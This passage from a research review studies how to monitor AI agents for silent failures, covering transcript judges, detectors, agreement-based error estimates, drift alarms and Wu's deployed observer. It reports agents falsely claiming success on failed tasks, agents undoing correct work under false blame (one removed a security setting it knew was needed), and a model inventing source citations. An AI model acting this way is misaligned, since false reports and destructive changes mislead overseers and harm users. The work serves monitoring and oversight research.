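| τ²-bench, airline | 393 | 45% |
| τ²-bench, retail | 895 | 47% |
| τ²-bench, telecom | 442 | 3% |
| AppWorld | 1,879 | 76% |

Advani used text patterns to sort the closing messages of failed τ²-bench runs into claims of success, with phrases such as "has been processed", and admissions of failure, with phrases such as "I cannot". About a fifth of the failures matched both sets of patterns or neither, so the true share of each kind could be higher. In a sample of 200, the labels matched a human reader's in 91.5% of cases.

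AppWorld agents write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish, so their reports need no interpretation. But Advani kept only runs that reported a status, from the two agent designs that sometimes report failure, so the 76% does not apply to all failed runs on AppWorld.

The share of failed τ²-bench runs in which the agent claimed success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and in these runs it tended to argue that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. On AppWorld, false claims of success were more common on easy tasks (88%) than on the hardest ones (70%).

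In telecom, unlike the other domains, the simulated customer can also inspect and change the state of the system, for example on a faulty phone. This may discourage false claims or expose them before the run ends. But telecom is the only such domain, with 15 false successes, and it has other differences from the rest.

### What the judges responded to

Advani asked five judges whether the agent had completed its task, using about 200 τ²-bench runs divided roughly equally between false and true successes. The five prompts were a plain question, a checklist, an instruction to go through the run step by step, a version without the closing message, and a version without any of the agent's own text. Three judges also received the benchmark's full description of what the agent had to do:

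| Judge | AUROC across five prompts | With the full task description |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576–0.640 | 0.632 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.517–0.573 | – |
| o3-mini | 0.478–0.554 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.458–0.545 | 0.529 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.479–0.538 | 0.528 |

No combination exceeded 0.65. Other studies also found transcript judges weak. The judge on SILENT-Bench performed near chance, and Dubey's judge missed most cases of corrupted content. Models newer than the judges Advani tested may do better.

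Advani attributes the result to confident language. Three of the judges rated failed runs 0.27 to 0.36 more complete, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the agent claimed success than when it admitted failure. The wording therefore affects these judges, but an admission of failure is real evidence, so a good judge might also be surer that those runs failed. Removing the closing message raised Claude's AUROC from 0.576 to 0.640 but lowered DeepSeek-R1's from 0.573 to 0.551. With all of the agent's text removed, the judges' AUROCs ranged from 0.479 to 0.605, so confident language can be only part of the explanation.

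On AppWorld, the judges saw a list of the agent's API calls. According to Advani, they treated long, varied lists as a sign of completion, even when the agent had only read data. GPT-4o scored highest, with an AUROC of 0.537, when reminded that reading alone cannot complete a task that requires a change. But this test compared failed runs where the agent claimed success with failed runs where it reported failure. A perfect judge would rate both groups as incomplete and score 0.5, so the AppWorld figures do not show how well judges detect failure.

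### Word counts that beat the judges

Advani also trained simple detectors on labelled runs. They count words and word pairs, give more weight to those that are rare in other runs, and learn which ones predict false success. On τ²-bench tasks that were not in the training data, the AUROC was 0.834, well above the best judge's. A much larger neural network did no better. Combining the detector with the best judge raised the AUROC slightly, to 0.855, so the judge added some information.

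The AppWorld detector counts API calls instead of words and reached 0.95. Since that dataset contains only failures, the detector must have learned to separate false claims of success from admitted failures. An operator can already tell those apart from the agent's reported status. The 0.95 is evidence that the two groups behave differently, but not that the detector could pick out false successes among runs that report success.

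These detectors need labels, so they are not evidence that label-free detection works. They also depend on the vocabulary of the domain they were trained on. When Advani trained them on airline runs and tested them on retail runs, or vice versa, the AUROC was at most about 0.70. Adding 50 labelled examples of each class from the new domain raised it to 0.79, and adding 100 raised it to 0.83.

One comparison in the paper exaggerates the detector's advantage. Advani reports that flagging 10% of runs caught 72% of false successes with the detector but only 13% with the best judge. The published precision and recall imply that about 7% of the runs in the detector's test were false successes, compared with about 46% in the judge's test. Even a perfect judge could catch only about 22% of the false successes in its test by flagging 10% of the runs. AUROC does not depend on these proportions, so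 it is fairer to compare the detector's AUROC of 0.83 with the judge's 0.64.

### Agents that check their own work

Before it finishes, an agent can run tests or inspect its results. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied how reliable this is for ten agents that work in a command shell. For each run, they:

1. used language models to find the first point at which the agent had a complete solution;
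2. replayed the run up to that point in a fresh environment;
3. scored the solution with the benchmark's official tests;
4. compared the score with the outcome of the agent's own check.

The agents checked their solutions in 99.5% of runs. They detected 61.4% of wrong solutions, and when they flagged an error, the solution was wrong 92.7% of the time. But only 51.5% of the solutions that passed their checks were correct.

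That last figure depends on how hard the tasks were. The published rates imply that about 31% of first solutions were correct, so passing the checks raised the probability that a solution was correct from 31% to 52%. If 80% of first solutions had been correct, about 90% of those that passed the same checks would have been correct.

Such a check is partly independent of the agent. In one of the study's examples, a script has to wait until a database is ready. The agent wrote its own code to split the database's address into parts, then tried an address that included a port number. The database program reported that no database called "db:5432" existed, which showed that the code had treated the server name and port as the database name. The agent could not have produced this evidence just by rereading its code.

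But the agent chose the test, and the script would have passed if the agent had tried only addresses its code could handle. An agent that misunderstands the task can also write a test that contains the same misunderstanding. Luo and colleagues did not have another model check the same solutions, so we cannot tell from their results how many of the missed errors came from this kind of misunderstanding and how many from tests that were too weak.

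The agents also repaired only 49.4% of the errors they detected. Even so, the work they did after their first complete solution raised accuracy by an average of 25 percentage points.

### Giving the second model different evidence

A second model is most useful as a view when it makes different errors from the agent and can examine evidence the agent did not select. A different model that reads only the transcript may avoid some of the agent's reasoning mistakes, but it cannot find a fact that is not in the transcript.

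*Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to send a slide deck to an internal group. The agent sends the right deck to the right group, and a judge that reads the transcript finds no harm. But the group includes an outside address, which a second judge finds by looking up the group's members.

In *VeriCUA* (2026), an agent had to record one video but recorded three. Two judges used for comparison accepted the run. A verifier that could inspect the machine after the run found all three clips in the media library and rejected the agent's claim.

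*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much judges improve when they can use tools to check an agent's work. The test covered 516 runs that involved web searches, files, databases and office programs. Judges could search the web or inspect the restored final state of the file, database and office tasks. Their F1 score averaged 0.72, which was 0.13 higher than when judges only read the transcript. This is a useful gain, but many verdicts were still wrong. The labels for 27 of the search runs came from a majority vote of six models, which could share errors, but these runs are too few to explain the result.

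For some tasks, ordinary code can inspect the application's state without a second model. In *OpenComputer* (2026), such a program agreed with human reviewers on 113 of 120 tasks, while a language-model judge using the same checklist agreed on 95. However, someone has to write a program for each task and know beforehand what a correct result looks like. A judge with access to the environment is less reliable but can examine tasks that have no such program.

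Better evidence does little if the agent can ignore the verdict, as the counting experiment by Dip and colleagues showed.

Even with access to the environment, a judge can share some of the agent's errors, for example when both read the same out-of-date database. If a customer asks to move a flight to "next Friday", both models may also choose the same wrong week, and the booking will match the agent's claim. The harness could catch that error by showing the customer the new date and asking for confirmation before changing the ticket.

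## Can agreement alone tell how many failures go undetected?

A monitor that flags individual runs does not show how many failures it misses. If it flags 5% of an agent's runs, the other 95% might contain almost no failures or many. An operator who knew that the agent fails in 12% of runs could conclude that the monitor misses failures in at least 7% of runs.

Under strict assumptions, totals over many tasks, such as how often two views agree, are enough to calculate the failure rate without knowing which runs failed.

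### The limit from two views

Suppose two models answer the same questions, each with one right answer. Whenever the models disagree, at least one is wrong. If e₁ and e₂ are their error rates and d is the share of questions on which they disagree, then:

d ≤ e₁ + e₂

The average of the two error rates is therefore at least d/2. For example, if two models disagree on 20% of questions, their average error rate is at least 10%.

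How often two models agree sets a lower limit on their errors but no upper limit. They could agree on every question and be wrong every time. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) starts from this asymmetry.

For yes/no questions, two wrong answers always match. If b is the share of questions that both models get wrong, the average error is exactly:

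(e₁ + e₂)/2 = d/2 + b

An operator can measure d but not b. It may be tempting to ignore the problem and use the agreement rate as an estimate of accuracy. An identity in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) shows when this works:

accuracy of model 1 − agreement = e₂ − 2b

The rate at which two models agree equals model 1's accuracy only if model 1 is also wrong on exactly half of model 2's errors. If model 1 is wrong on more than half of them, agreement overstates its accuracy.

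Knowing one model's error rate gives an upper limit on the other's. When model 1 is wrong, either model 2 is wrong too or the two disagree, so model 1's error rate e₁ is at most e₂ + d, where e₂ is model 2's error rate and d is the rate at which they disagree. If trusted labels show that model 2 is wrong on 5% of questions and the models disagree on 8%, model 1 is wrong on at most 13%.

Sometimes the lower limit follows without comparing individual answers. In one of Corrada-Emmanuel's examples, two graders compared 25 pairs of chatbot replies and chose the first reply, the second or a tie. The dataset's creators, voting together as one grader, chose the first reply 5 times, the second 10 times and a tie 10 times. GPT-4 chose the first reply 4 times, the second 18 times and a tie 3 times. GPT-4 chose the second reply eight more times than the creators did, so the graders must have disagreed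 on at least eight pairs. If each pair has one right verdict, they made at least eight mistakes between them.

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) turns this logic into an alarm. The user sets a minimum standard for the judges, and the alarm sounds if their answers prove that at least one judge falls below it. The alarm is never false, but like other consistency checks, it misses errors that all the judges share.

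### Three views with independent errors

With three views, an operator can estimate each view's accuracy, provided that their errors are independent. Suppose that the questions have yes/no answers and that each view is equally accurate whether the right answer is yes or no. Two views agree when both are right or both are wrong, so views with accuracies p₁ and p₂ agree at a rate of:

A₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

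Let c = 2p − 1, which is 0 for a view that guesses and 1 for a view that is always right. The equation then simplifies to:

2A₁₂ − 1 = c₁c₂

The other two pairs give similar equations, which makes three equations for three unknowns. Multiplying the two that contain c₁ and dividing by the other gives:

c₁² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1)

Suppose views 1 and 2 agree on 74% of tasks, views 1 and 3 on 66%, and views 2 and 3 on 62%. The products c₁c₂, c₁c₃ and c₂c₃ are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. This gives c₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so c₁ = 0.8, c₂ = 0.6 and c₃ = 0.4. These values correspond to accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, calculated without knowing the right answer to any task.

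The negative square root gives accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%, which produce the same agreement rates, so the operator has to assume that the views are better than chance.

Two views do not give enough information to estimate their accuracies exactly. A product of 0.48 fits accuracies of 90% and 80%, but also 100% and 74%. If the views are independent and both are better than chance, each must be at least 74% accurate in this example, which limits its error rate to 26%.

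The estimate also needs many tasks. With only 100, views 2 and 3 could easily agree on 57 tasks instead of 62 by chance, and the formula would then estimate view 1's accuracy at 102%.

### Judges that favour one verdict

Judges of an agent's work are often more accurate on successful runs than on failed ones. The rates published by Luo and colleagues imply that agents accepted about 89% of their correct solutions but detected only 61% of the wrong ones.

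The simple formula gives a biased error rate when all the judges make mistakes more often on failed runs than on good ones, because their errors are then not independent overall. Suppose 90% of runs are good, and three judges each accept 95% of the good runs and detect 50% of the failures. Even if their errors are independent within each group, the formula gives each judge an error rate of 7.3%, but the true rate is 9.5%.

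Allowing for this difference leaves seven unknowns: the share of good runs, and each of the three judges' accuracy on good runs and on failed runs. Three yes/no verdicts can form eight patterns, whose frequencies add up to 1, so they provide seven independent measurements. Corrada-Emmanuel (2023), in *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data*, solves the resulting equations exactly and obtains two candidate answers. With two judges, there would be only three measurements for five unknowns.

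Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, use a similar structure for larger groups of classifiers, where the covariance of any two classifiers' answers is the product of two numbers, one for each classifier, like c₁c₂. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, report agreement-based estimates within a few percent of the true accuracy on two real datasets, although Corrada-Emmanuel disputes their solution for the case of independent errors.

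### Steinhardt and Liang's general result

*Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) extends the method to any number of classes and to finer measures of error, such as how much probability a model gave to the right answer.

The three-view assumption requires the input to split into three parts that are independent once the right label is known. Suppose a diagnosis is based on a scan, a blood test and a questionnaire. Among patients with the disease, an unusual scan must not make an unusual blood test more likely, and the same must hold among healthy people. The model's error measure must also be a sum of contributions from the three parts.

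When each view gives a definite answer, the frequency of any combination of answers i, j and k is:

P(i, j, k) = Σ π_y · P₁(i | y) · P₂(j | y) · P₃(k | y)

The sum runs over the possible correct labels y. π_y is the share of inputs with label y, and P₁(i | y) is the probability that view 1 answers i when the correct label is y. An operator can count the combinations on the left side without labels, and the method solves for the quantities on the right side. Steinhardt and Liang prove that the method works even if the new inputs look nothing like the training data, as long as the three-view assumption holds.

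Halving the estimate's error takes about four times as many inputs. The method also needs more inputs if one class is rare or if the views barely distinguish between classes. Both conditions are likely when an agent seldom fails and its failures look normal.

The solution does not show which label belongs to which class. If somebody swapped the definitions of 0 and 1 after training, the model's right answers would become wrong, but the unlabelled data would look the same. Steinhardt and Liang choose the assignment that gives the lowest error and call that error the "optimistic risk". It equals the true error only if the model's predictions still correspond to the right labels on average.

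Their experiment used images of handwritten digits built to satisfy the assumption. Each image combined three pictures of the same digit, taking every third pixel from each. They trained a model on 10,000 of these images, dimmed the test images by varying amounts, and estimated the model's error from 10,000 unlabelled test images. The estimates followed the true error closely, but the experiment cannot show how often real data satisfy the assumption.

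Steinhardt and Liang call the three-view assumption the most restrictive part of their method. For example, people write the digit 4 in several ways, so the parts of an ordinary image of a 4 are related even when the label is known. One remedy is to treat each way of writing it as a separate class, provided the views contain enough information to distinguish them. For an agent, easy and hard tasks might need separate classes for the same reason.

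### An error that all views share

Suppose all views give the same wrong answer on 10% of tasks and are independently 90% accurate on the rest. On the remaining tasks, two views agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Their overall agreement is:

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.82 = 0.838

Every pair agrees equally often, so c² = 2 × 0.838 − 1 = 0.676. This corresponds to an accuracy of 91.1% and an estimated error of about 9%. The true error is 10% from the shared mistakes plus 9% from the independent ones, or 19%. The gap widens as the views share more errors:

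| Tasks with a shared error | Agreement | Estimated error | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 5% | 82.9% | 9.4% | 14.5% |
| 10% | 83.8% | 8.9% | 19.0% |
| 20% | 85.6% | 7.8% | 28.0% |

The estimate falls as the true error rises, because shared errors increase agreement.

Adding views of the same kind does not help. A fourth view would also agree with each of the others on 83.8% of tasks, so any three of them would give the same estimate. With many views, an operator might notice that unanimous answers are more common than independence predicts, but could not tell whether those answers are right. If the shared answers on those 10% of tasks were right instead of wrong, the true error would be 9%, but the operator would see the same answers.

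Impossible results can sometimes reveal correlated errors. Corrada-Emmanuel uses results such as an estimated accuracy above 100% to reject groups of classifiers whose errors are too closely related. On three standard datasets, the remaining groups sometimes gave estimates within 1% of the truth, but even small correlations remained a problem. This check would miss the correlated errors in the example above, because the formula gives a plausible accuracy of 91.1%.

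Language-model judges sometimes all err on the same item. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports that all 32 judges disagreed with the human reference on 38, 8 and 4 items in three datasets. If their errors were independent, we would expect far fewer than one such item in each dataset, although difficult items might explain some of the excess.

### Ten verdicts from one judge

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) contains the most direct test on language models. Seven open models judged whether responses to 250 reasoning questions agreed with a reference answer. Each model judged every response ten times under each of three prompts, one of which omitted the reference answer. Counting the easier and harder questions separately gave 42 settings.

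Zhang and Martinez estimated the judges' error rates from the repeated verdicts alone, then compared the estimates with human labels. A judge's total error is the share of wrong responses it accepted plus the share of right responses it rejected, so a judge that guesses scores 1. A model that assumed independent errors underestimated the total error in all 42 settings, by a median of 0.31.

The judges tended to repeat their verdicts, whether right or wrong. On the easier questions, ten verdicts carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. More repeats would add little, since the equivalent number of independent verdicts cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between verdicts on the same response. For the smallest model, ρ was 0.885 under the standard prompt, so an unlimited number of repeats would carry only as much information as 1.13 independent verdicts.

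Zhang and Martinez then added ρ to the statistical model as another unknown, which requires at least five verdicts per response. On the easier questions, the new 95% intervals contained the true rate of wrongly accepted responses in 90% of settings, compared with none before. But the intervals were 53 percentage points wide on average, so they often gave little information about how good the judge was. The corrected model still underestimated the total error in 26 of the 42 settings.

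Like the simpler formulas, this correction assumes that a judge accepts right responses more often than wrong ones. In seven settings with harder questions and no reference answer, this assumption was false, and the model ranked responses worse than chance. The correction also fails when a judge always repeats itself, because its verdicts then contain no information about how often it is wrong.

### Detecting that a classifier has got worse

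An operator may only need to know whether a system has become less accurate since its last proper test. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025, NeurIPS) addresses this question for classifiers with a method called D3M.

D3M looks for disagreement between the deployed classifier and alternatives that fit the original data about equally well. If this disagreement is much greater on new inputs, the original data no longer determine the right answers, and the deployed classifier may be making more mistakes.

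The method has three steps:

1. Train a neural network whose last layer gives a probability distribution over its output scores. Sampling from this distribution produces many slightly different sets of predictions.
2. Draw a batch of normal inputs that were not used in training. Sample 5,000 sets of predictions and record the largest share of the batch on which any set differs from the main prediction. Repeat this for 1,000 batches.
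3. Calculate the same maximum for a batch of new inputs. Raise an alarm if it exceeds a chosen percentile of the earlier values, such as the 90th.

The last two steps need no labels, and the monitor does not have to keep the training data. An operator can set an approximate false-alarm rate, as with a monitor based on trusted runs.

Nguyen and colleagues prove guarantees for an idealised version of the monitor that can search all sufficiently accurate classifiers. The proofs assume two classes, independent inputs and a fixed labelling rule. If none of these classifiers disagrees with the deployed one more on the new inputs than on the old ones, the false-alarm rate is at most slightly above the chosen level, given enough training data. If the largest possible disagreement has risen, the monitor detects this with high probability, given enough new inputs. If the deployed classifier has deteriorated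 but the largest possible disagreement has not risen, the detection rate is only of the same order as the chosen false-alarm rate.

These guarantees concern disagreement, and the paper's argument that more disagreement means more errors has a gap. A lemma in the appendix states that this holds if disagreement rises by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ limits how much the probability of any event can change between the old and new inputs, and ε is a small error rate. But disagreement between two fixed classifiers is itself such an event, so its probability can rise by at most κ, and the lemma's condition can never hold when the inputs have changed. Under the paper's assumptions, the converse does hold, so a real loss of accuracy makes at least one good alternative disagree more.

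Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three datasets where classifiers were known to deteriorate. The table gives the share of batches that raised an alarm, by batch size:

| Dataset | 10 inputs | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, patients from other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% | 93% | 99% |
| Everyday images, newly collected | 40% | 45% | 74% | 91% | 99% |
| Tissue slides from another hospital | 89% | 93% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

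The results for small batches varied widely between training runs. The averages include only runs with a false-alarm rate below 10% on normal data, and Nguyen and colleagues kept training new versions until ten met this condition. An operator could apply the same filter without labels, but the table does not show how many attempts were needed.

D3M was also tested on a classifier that used hospital records to predict whether patients would die within 14 days. When later records caused little loss of accuracy, D3M raised few alarms. When the classifier was trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested on increasing shares of patients over 85, its accuracy fell clearly, and both D3M and the competing methods detected the change.

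### What would have to hold for agents

D3M would work on an agent only if the agent's output fit into a few classes, such as approving or refusing a refund. The operator would also need a way to sample alternatives that are about as accurate as the agent. D3M samples them from the last layer of a network that it trains, which an operator using a closed model cannot do. Repeated runs of the agent might substitute for these samples, but the proofs do not cover them.

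The labelling rule would also have to stay the same. If an airline stops refunding a type of ticket, an answer that used to be right becomes wrong, even though customers send the same requests. The agent and all its alternatives might still agree on the old policy, so there would be no disagreement to trigger D3M's alarm. An out-of-date database causes the same problem.

Estimating a failure rate requires several verdicts on the same run. A second run does not provide another verdict on the first, because it may succeed where the first failed. The verdicts must also be clearly better than chance, because otherwise the three-view formula divides by a number close to zero. Many of the transcript judges that Advani tested would not meet this condition.

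Errors are most likely to be independent when the verdicts are based on different evidence. For a booking agent, an operator might combine a program that compares the agent's claim with the database, a judge that reads the conversation, and a record of whether the customer complained within a week. If the agent books the wrong Friday, the customer will probably complain even if the program and the judge miss the mistake. If the agent charges slightly too much, nobody may notice, and all three verdicts would be wrong. To find out how often that happens, somebody has to check a sample of the runs that all three accepted.

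## How should such a monitor be run and tested in deployment?

Suppose an agent completes 10,000 runs and 2% of them fail. A monitor that catches half of the failures and wrongly flags 10% of the good runs would produce these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Good runs | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

Only 100 of the 1,080 alarms are real failures, a precision of about 9%. To reach 50% precision while catching half of the failures, the monitor could flag only about 1% of the good runs. Naagarajan and Streif calculate that their detector would have a precision of 6% if 1% of runs failed.

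Reviewers can use the monitor's scores to decide which runs to read first, but not to establish which runs failed. A random 1,080 runs would contain about 22 failures, compared with 100 among the 1,080 flagged runs. If reviewers have time for only 200 runs, they can read the 200 with the highest scores, so their capacity determines the threshold. Naagarajan and Streif recommend this use, but they warn that someone could also use a detector to find failed runs and quietly drop them, so they advise keeping the alerts in the audit trail.

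A monitor can meet its false-alarm target by never raising an alarm. In tests for *PrefixGuard* (2026), a system that warns of failures during a run, 25 of 48 monitors raised no alarms at a threshold meant to flag at most 10% of good runs. These monitors sorted runs into a limited number of risk states, and so many good runs reached the riskiest state that flagging it would have exceeded the 10% limit. An operator who sees no alarms could wrongly conclude that the agent never fails.

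### What false alarms cost

If a reviewer needs five minutes per run, reviewing the 1,080 flagged runs takes 90 hours, or almost an hour for each failure found. Withholding every flagged answer would take less work, but it would block 980 good answers along with the 100 wrong ones.

People who receive too many false alarms tend to silence them. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) examines nine years of changes to a public collection of rules for detecting cyberattacks. When a rule fires too often, an analyst can add an exclusion, which stops the alarm in a particular circumstance. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% were still in force after three years. Exclusions lasted about as long when no other rule covered the same type of attack. The study did not involve agents, but an exclusion such as "ignore mismatches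 in hotel bookings" could hide real failures long after the original problem had gone. Giving each exclusion an expiry date would force someone to reconsider it.

Another risk of sending alarms back to the agent for correction is that it may change correct work in response to a false alarm. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 recent models on 365 tasks in which the agent's correct work was falsely blamed for a later problem. The agent had either inherited the work or just completed and checked it. Its files supported the work, but the facts that would have refuted the accusation were in systems it could not reach. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence.

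The researchers then replayed later events, such as connections to a server, to see whether the work still functioned. The share of runs in which agents had damaged it ranged from 12.5% with Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.1% with MiniMax-M2.7. In one task, a manager blamed a verified certificate setting for an error. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that no replacement certificate existed and that removing the setting would disable secure connections, but removed it anyway.

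Many of the accusations added pressure, such as an appeal to authority, so a neutral alarm might do less damage. But if agents reacted to the 980 false alarms as they did in this study, they would damage about 120 good runs even at the lowest rate, more than the 100 failures that the correct alarms could help repair.

Mao and colleagues also tested safeguards with two of the models in four harnesses:

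| Safeguard | Runs with damaged work |
|---|---|
| None | 41.9% |
| Instruction to require new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work | 13.2% |
| Harness blocks destructive actions until the agent cites such evidence or the user confirms again | 11.9% |
| The same block, activated only when the agent seems to accept blame or overlook evidence | 10.8% |

Every accusation in the benchmark was false, so these results do not show how often the safeguards would block a necessary repair.

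Even accurate alarms can do harm if they interrupt the agent. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on labelled runs to predict failure, with an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the harness either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On HotpotQA, these interventions reduced the success rate of an agent based on MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to at most 38.5%. They helped a little on a household simulation where agents nearly always failed, raising the success rate by at most 2.8 percentage points.

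Whether an intervention helps depends on three rates:

change in success rate = p · r − (1 − p) · d

Here p is the failure rate without the intervention, r is the share of failures it repairs, and d is the share of successes it turns into failures. If 2% of runs fail and the intervention repairs half of them, it helps only if it causes fewer than about 1% of the otherwise successful runs to fail.

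Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot in which the agent does 50 tasks with and without the intervention. The pilot can reveal serious harm before deployment. But at a failure rate of 2%, it would contain about one failure, too few to estimate r. Even if the intervention spoiled none of the other 49 runs, d could be as high as 6%. Dubey's repairs carried less risk of spoiling good runs because only exact checks triggered them.

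### Checks within a run and across runs

An operator can also sort alarms before people see them. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) tried this on an unfinished system for auditing company documents. The system had two known defects: it read every document as if it were an invoice, and its comparison step did not receive the other documents. The researchers ran it 220 times on artificial document sets, 100 with a planted error and 120 without.

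Each monitor's findings had a fixed severity level. Critical findings went to people, and less serious ones went to automatic tracking:

| Type of check | Findings | Sent to people |
|---|---|---|
| Within a run | 10,136 | 0 |
| Across runs | 97 | 23 |
| Against the list of expected documents | 220 | 220 |
| Total | 10,453 | 243 (2.3%) |

Nearly all the within-run findings came from one rule, which fired about 46 times per run because the system treated every document as an invoice. Such a constant count suggests a single permanent defect, and fixing it should remove thousands of alarms. Cross-run findings appeared in only 41% of runs, which suggests an intermittent problem. However, 74 of the 97 cross-run findings came from a timing check that the description of the monitors lists as within-run, which makes the contrast less clear.

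The sorting greatly reduced the number of findings people had to read, but it did not help them find the planted errors. The monitors produced indistinguishable patterns of findings whether or not the documents contained an error. Of the 243 findings sent to people, 220 came from a flaw in the test set-up, where hidden files made the system expect 20 documents instead of 10. The 2% therefore measures how much the rules reduced people's reading, not how many failures were among the findings they read.

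Checks within a run and checks across runs miss different failures. Suppose the agent extracts only half of the required fields from all ten documents in a run. Comparing those documents with each other reveals nothing unusual, but comparing the run with other runs does. If the agent makes the same mistake in every run, comparing runs doesn't reveal it either, but checking the output against a list of required fields still would.

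A statistical check can also have a threshold that its data can never reach. In a set of ten documents, none can lie more than 2.85 standard deviations from the average, because an extreme value also increases the standard deviation. Boston and colleagues set a threshold of 3 for one timing check within runs, although a run typically had about ten documents. That check produced none of the 10,453 findings.

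### Wu's observer

Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, gives a detailed account of a monitor in daily use. It runs in the same personal-assistant system in which a person had found about 70% of the silent failures by reading the output. The observer reads the system's finished texts each day and looks for errors that a model has turned into plausible content. It starts with five fixed rules, which flag:

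- error codes or other technical messages in a text meant for the user;
- strong claims, such as "research shows", based on weak sources;
- exact phrases from earlier fabrications;
- forced comparisons between subjects without a label for the strength of the evidence;
- repeated filler, or headings with no content below them.

If a rule fires, a judge reads the text and must quote its evidence word for word. A program discards any quotation it cannot find in the text and rejects the judge's report if none remain. Wu added this requirement after an early version of the observer wrongly reported that a complete text broke off mid-word. The observer had received only the first 2,000 characters, which ended mid-word. The requirement filters out invented quotations, but a judge can still draw a wrong conclusion from a real one.

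Wu tested the rules on real incidents and on texts written for the purpose:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Past incidents within the observer's reach | 3 of 24 fully, 5 partly, 16 not at all |
| Known patterns caught by the rules | 6 of 6 |
| New patterns caught by the rules | 0 of 4 |
| Clean texts wrongly flagged | 0 of 4 |

The 16 incidents that the observer could not detect left no faulty text to check. In some, a job never ran or a service stopped without notice. Wu had written the rules from the six known patterns, so catching those shows only that the observer would detect a repeat. The judge might detect new patterns, but by default it receives a text only after a rule has fired, so it would have received none of the four new cases.

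Wu also disabled each rule in turn and confirmed that the monitor no longer detected the incident that rule was meant to catch. This guards against rules that appear in the code but do nothing. The same system once had 67 checks that ran empty commands for months.

### Criteria fixed before the data

The person who builds a monitor usually wants it to succeed and can easily interpret unclear results in its favour. Wu therefore set the conditions for putting the observer into full operation before looking at its trial results:

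1. No recurring cause of false alarms remains.
2. The observer has found at least one real failure or has raised no alarms.
3. Days without alarms cost almost no model calls.

During the trial, the observer recorded its verdicts but could not affect quality scores or alert anyone. Its first run, just before the trial officially began, produced a false alarm about repeated star ratings, which Wu fixed the same day. The next 26 days passed without a verdict, so the observer met the conditions. The second condition is weak, because a monitor that can never raise an alarm would also meet it. Wu acknowledges that the observer's value in live use remained unproven.

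Wu also fixed the rules for analysing live operation in advance. The observer issued no verdicts over 12 recorded days. With no alarms, precision is undefined (0/0), and under the rules, Wu could not report the quiet period as a success.

By 5 October, the observer had issued no verdicts for another 56 days, although the texts still contained errors. During that time, the operator noticed two wrong source labels in a nightly report, one of which used a category that did not exist. None of the five rules could detect this mistake, so Wu added a sixth the same day.

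### Failures of the observer itself

Wu recorded ten silent failures of the observer during its development and first weeks of operation. For five days, it scanned three disabled jobs instead of the active ones and logged success. Its automatic tests added invented results to the real score history for about two months. The program that started the observer never loaded the setting for full operation, so changing it would have had no effect.

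Wu found the last two problems by checking the switch and the data before putting the observer into operation. Another fault appeared on the first day, when reports wrongly described the verdicts as affecting the quality scores, which had not changed. In ordinary operation, the observer did not properly catch any of the ten failures. People found most of them by reading the code or checking the observer's reports against the original data.

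In later audits, Wu asked what each check in the wider system would report if the thing it was supposed to verify had already failed. One check approved an audit log even after someone had deleted the whole log. Another, which scanned for leaked passwords and keys, printed "no leaks" even when the scanner could not run. A useful monitor needs a separate result for "could not check", so that operators don't mistake a check that failed to run for one that found no problems.

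As in Wu's first study, the results come from one system and no independent annotators took part. The detection rates are weak evidence about other deployments, but using a trial period, setting criteria in advance and disabling each rule would work elsewhere.

### Planting known faults

To measure a shared blind spot, an operator can cause failures on purpose and see which ones all the views miss:

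1. Choose tasks that the agent normally completes, and run them in an isolated copy of the environment.
2. Introduce one fault per run, for example in a tool result, the stored data or the agent's request.
3. Confirm that the run ended in a silent failure. Leave out runs in which the agent recovered or reported a problem.
4. Record separately whether each view flagged the run.

The failures that no view flagged belong to the shared blind spot. The result depends heavily on the choice of faults, as *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (Ye and Lin, 2026) shows with agents that look up values in electronic component datasheets. Ye and Lin found that one model gave correct values but invented the source text. It had never opened the datasheet, because a setting that enforced the output format had blocked its tool calls.

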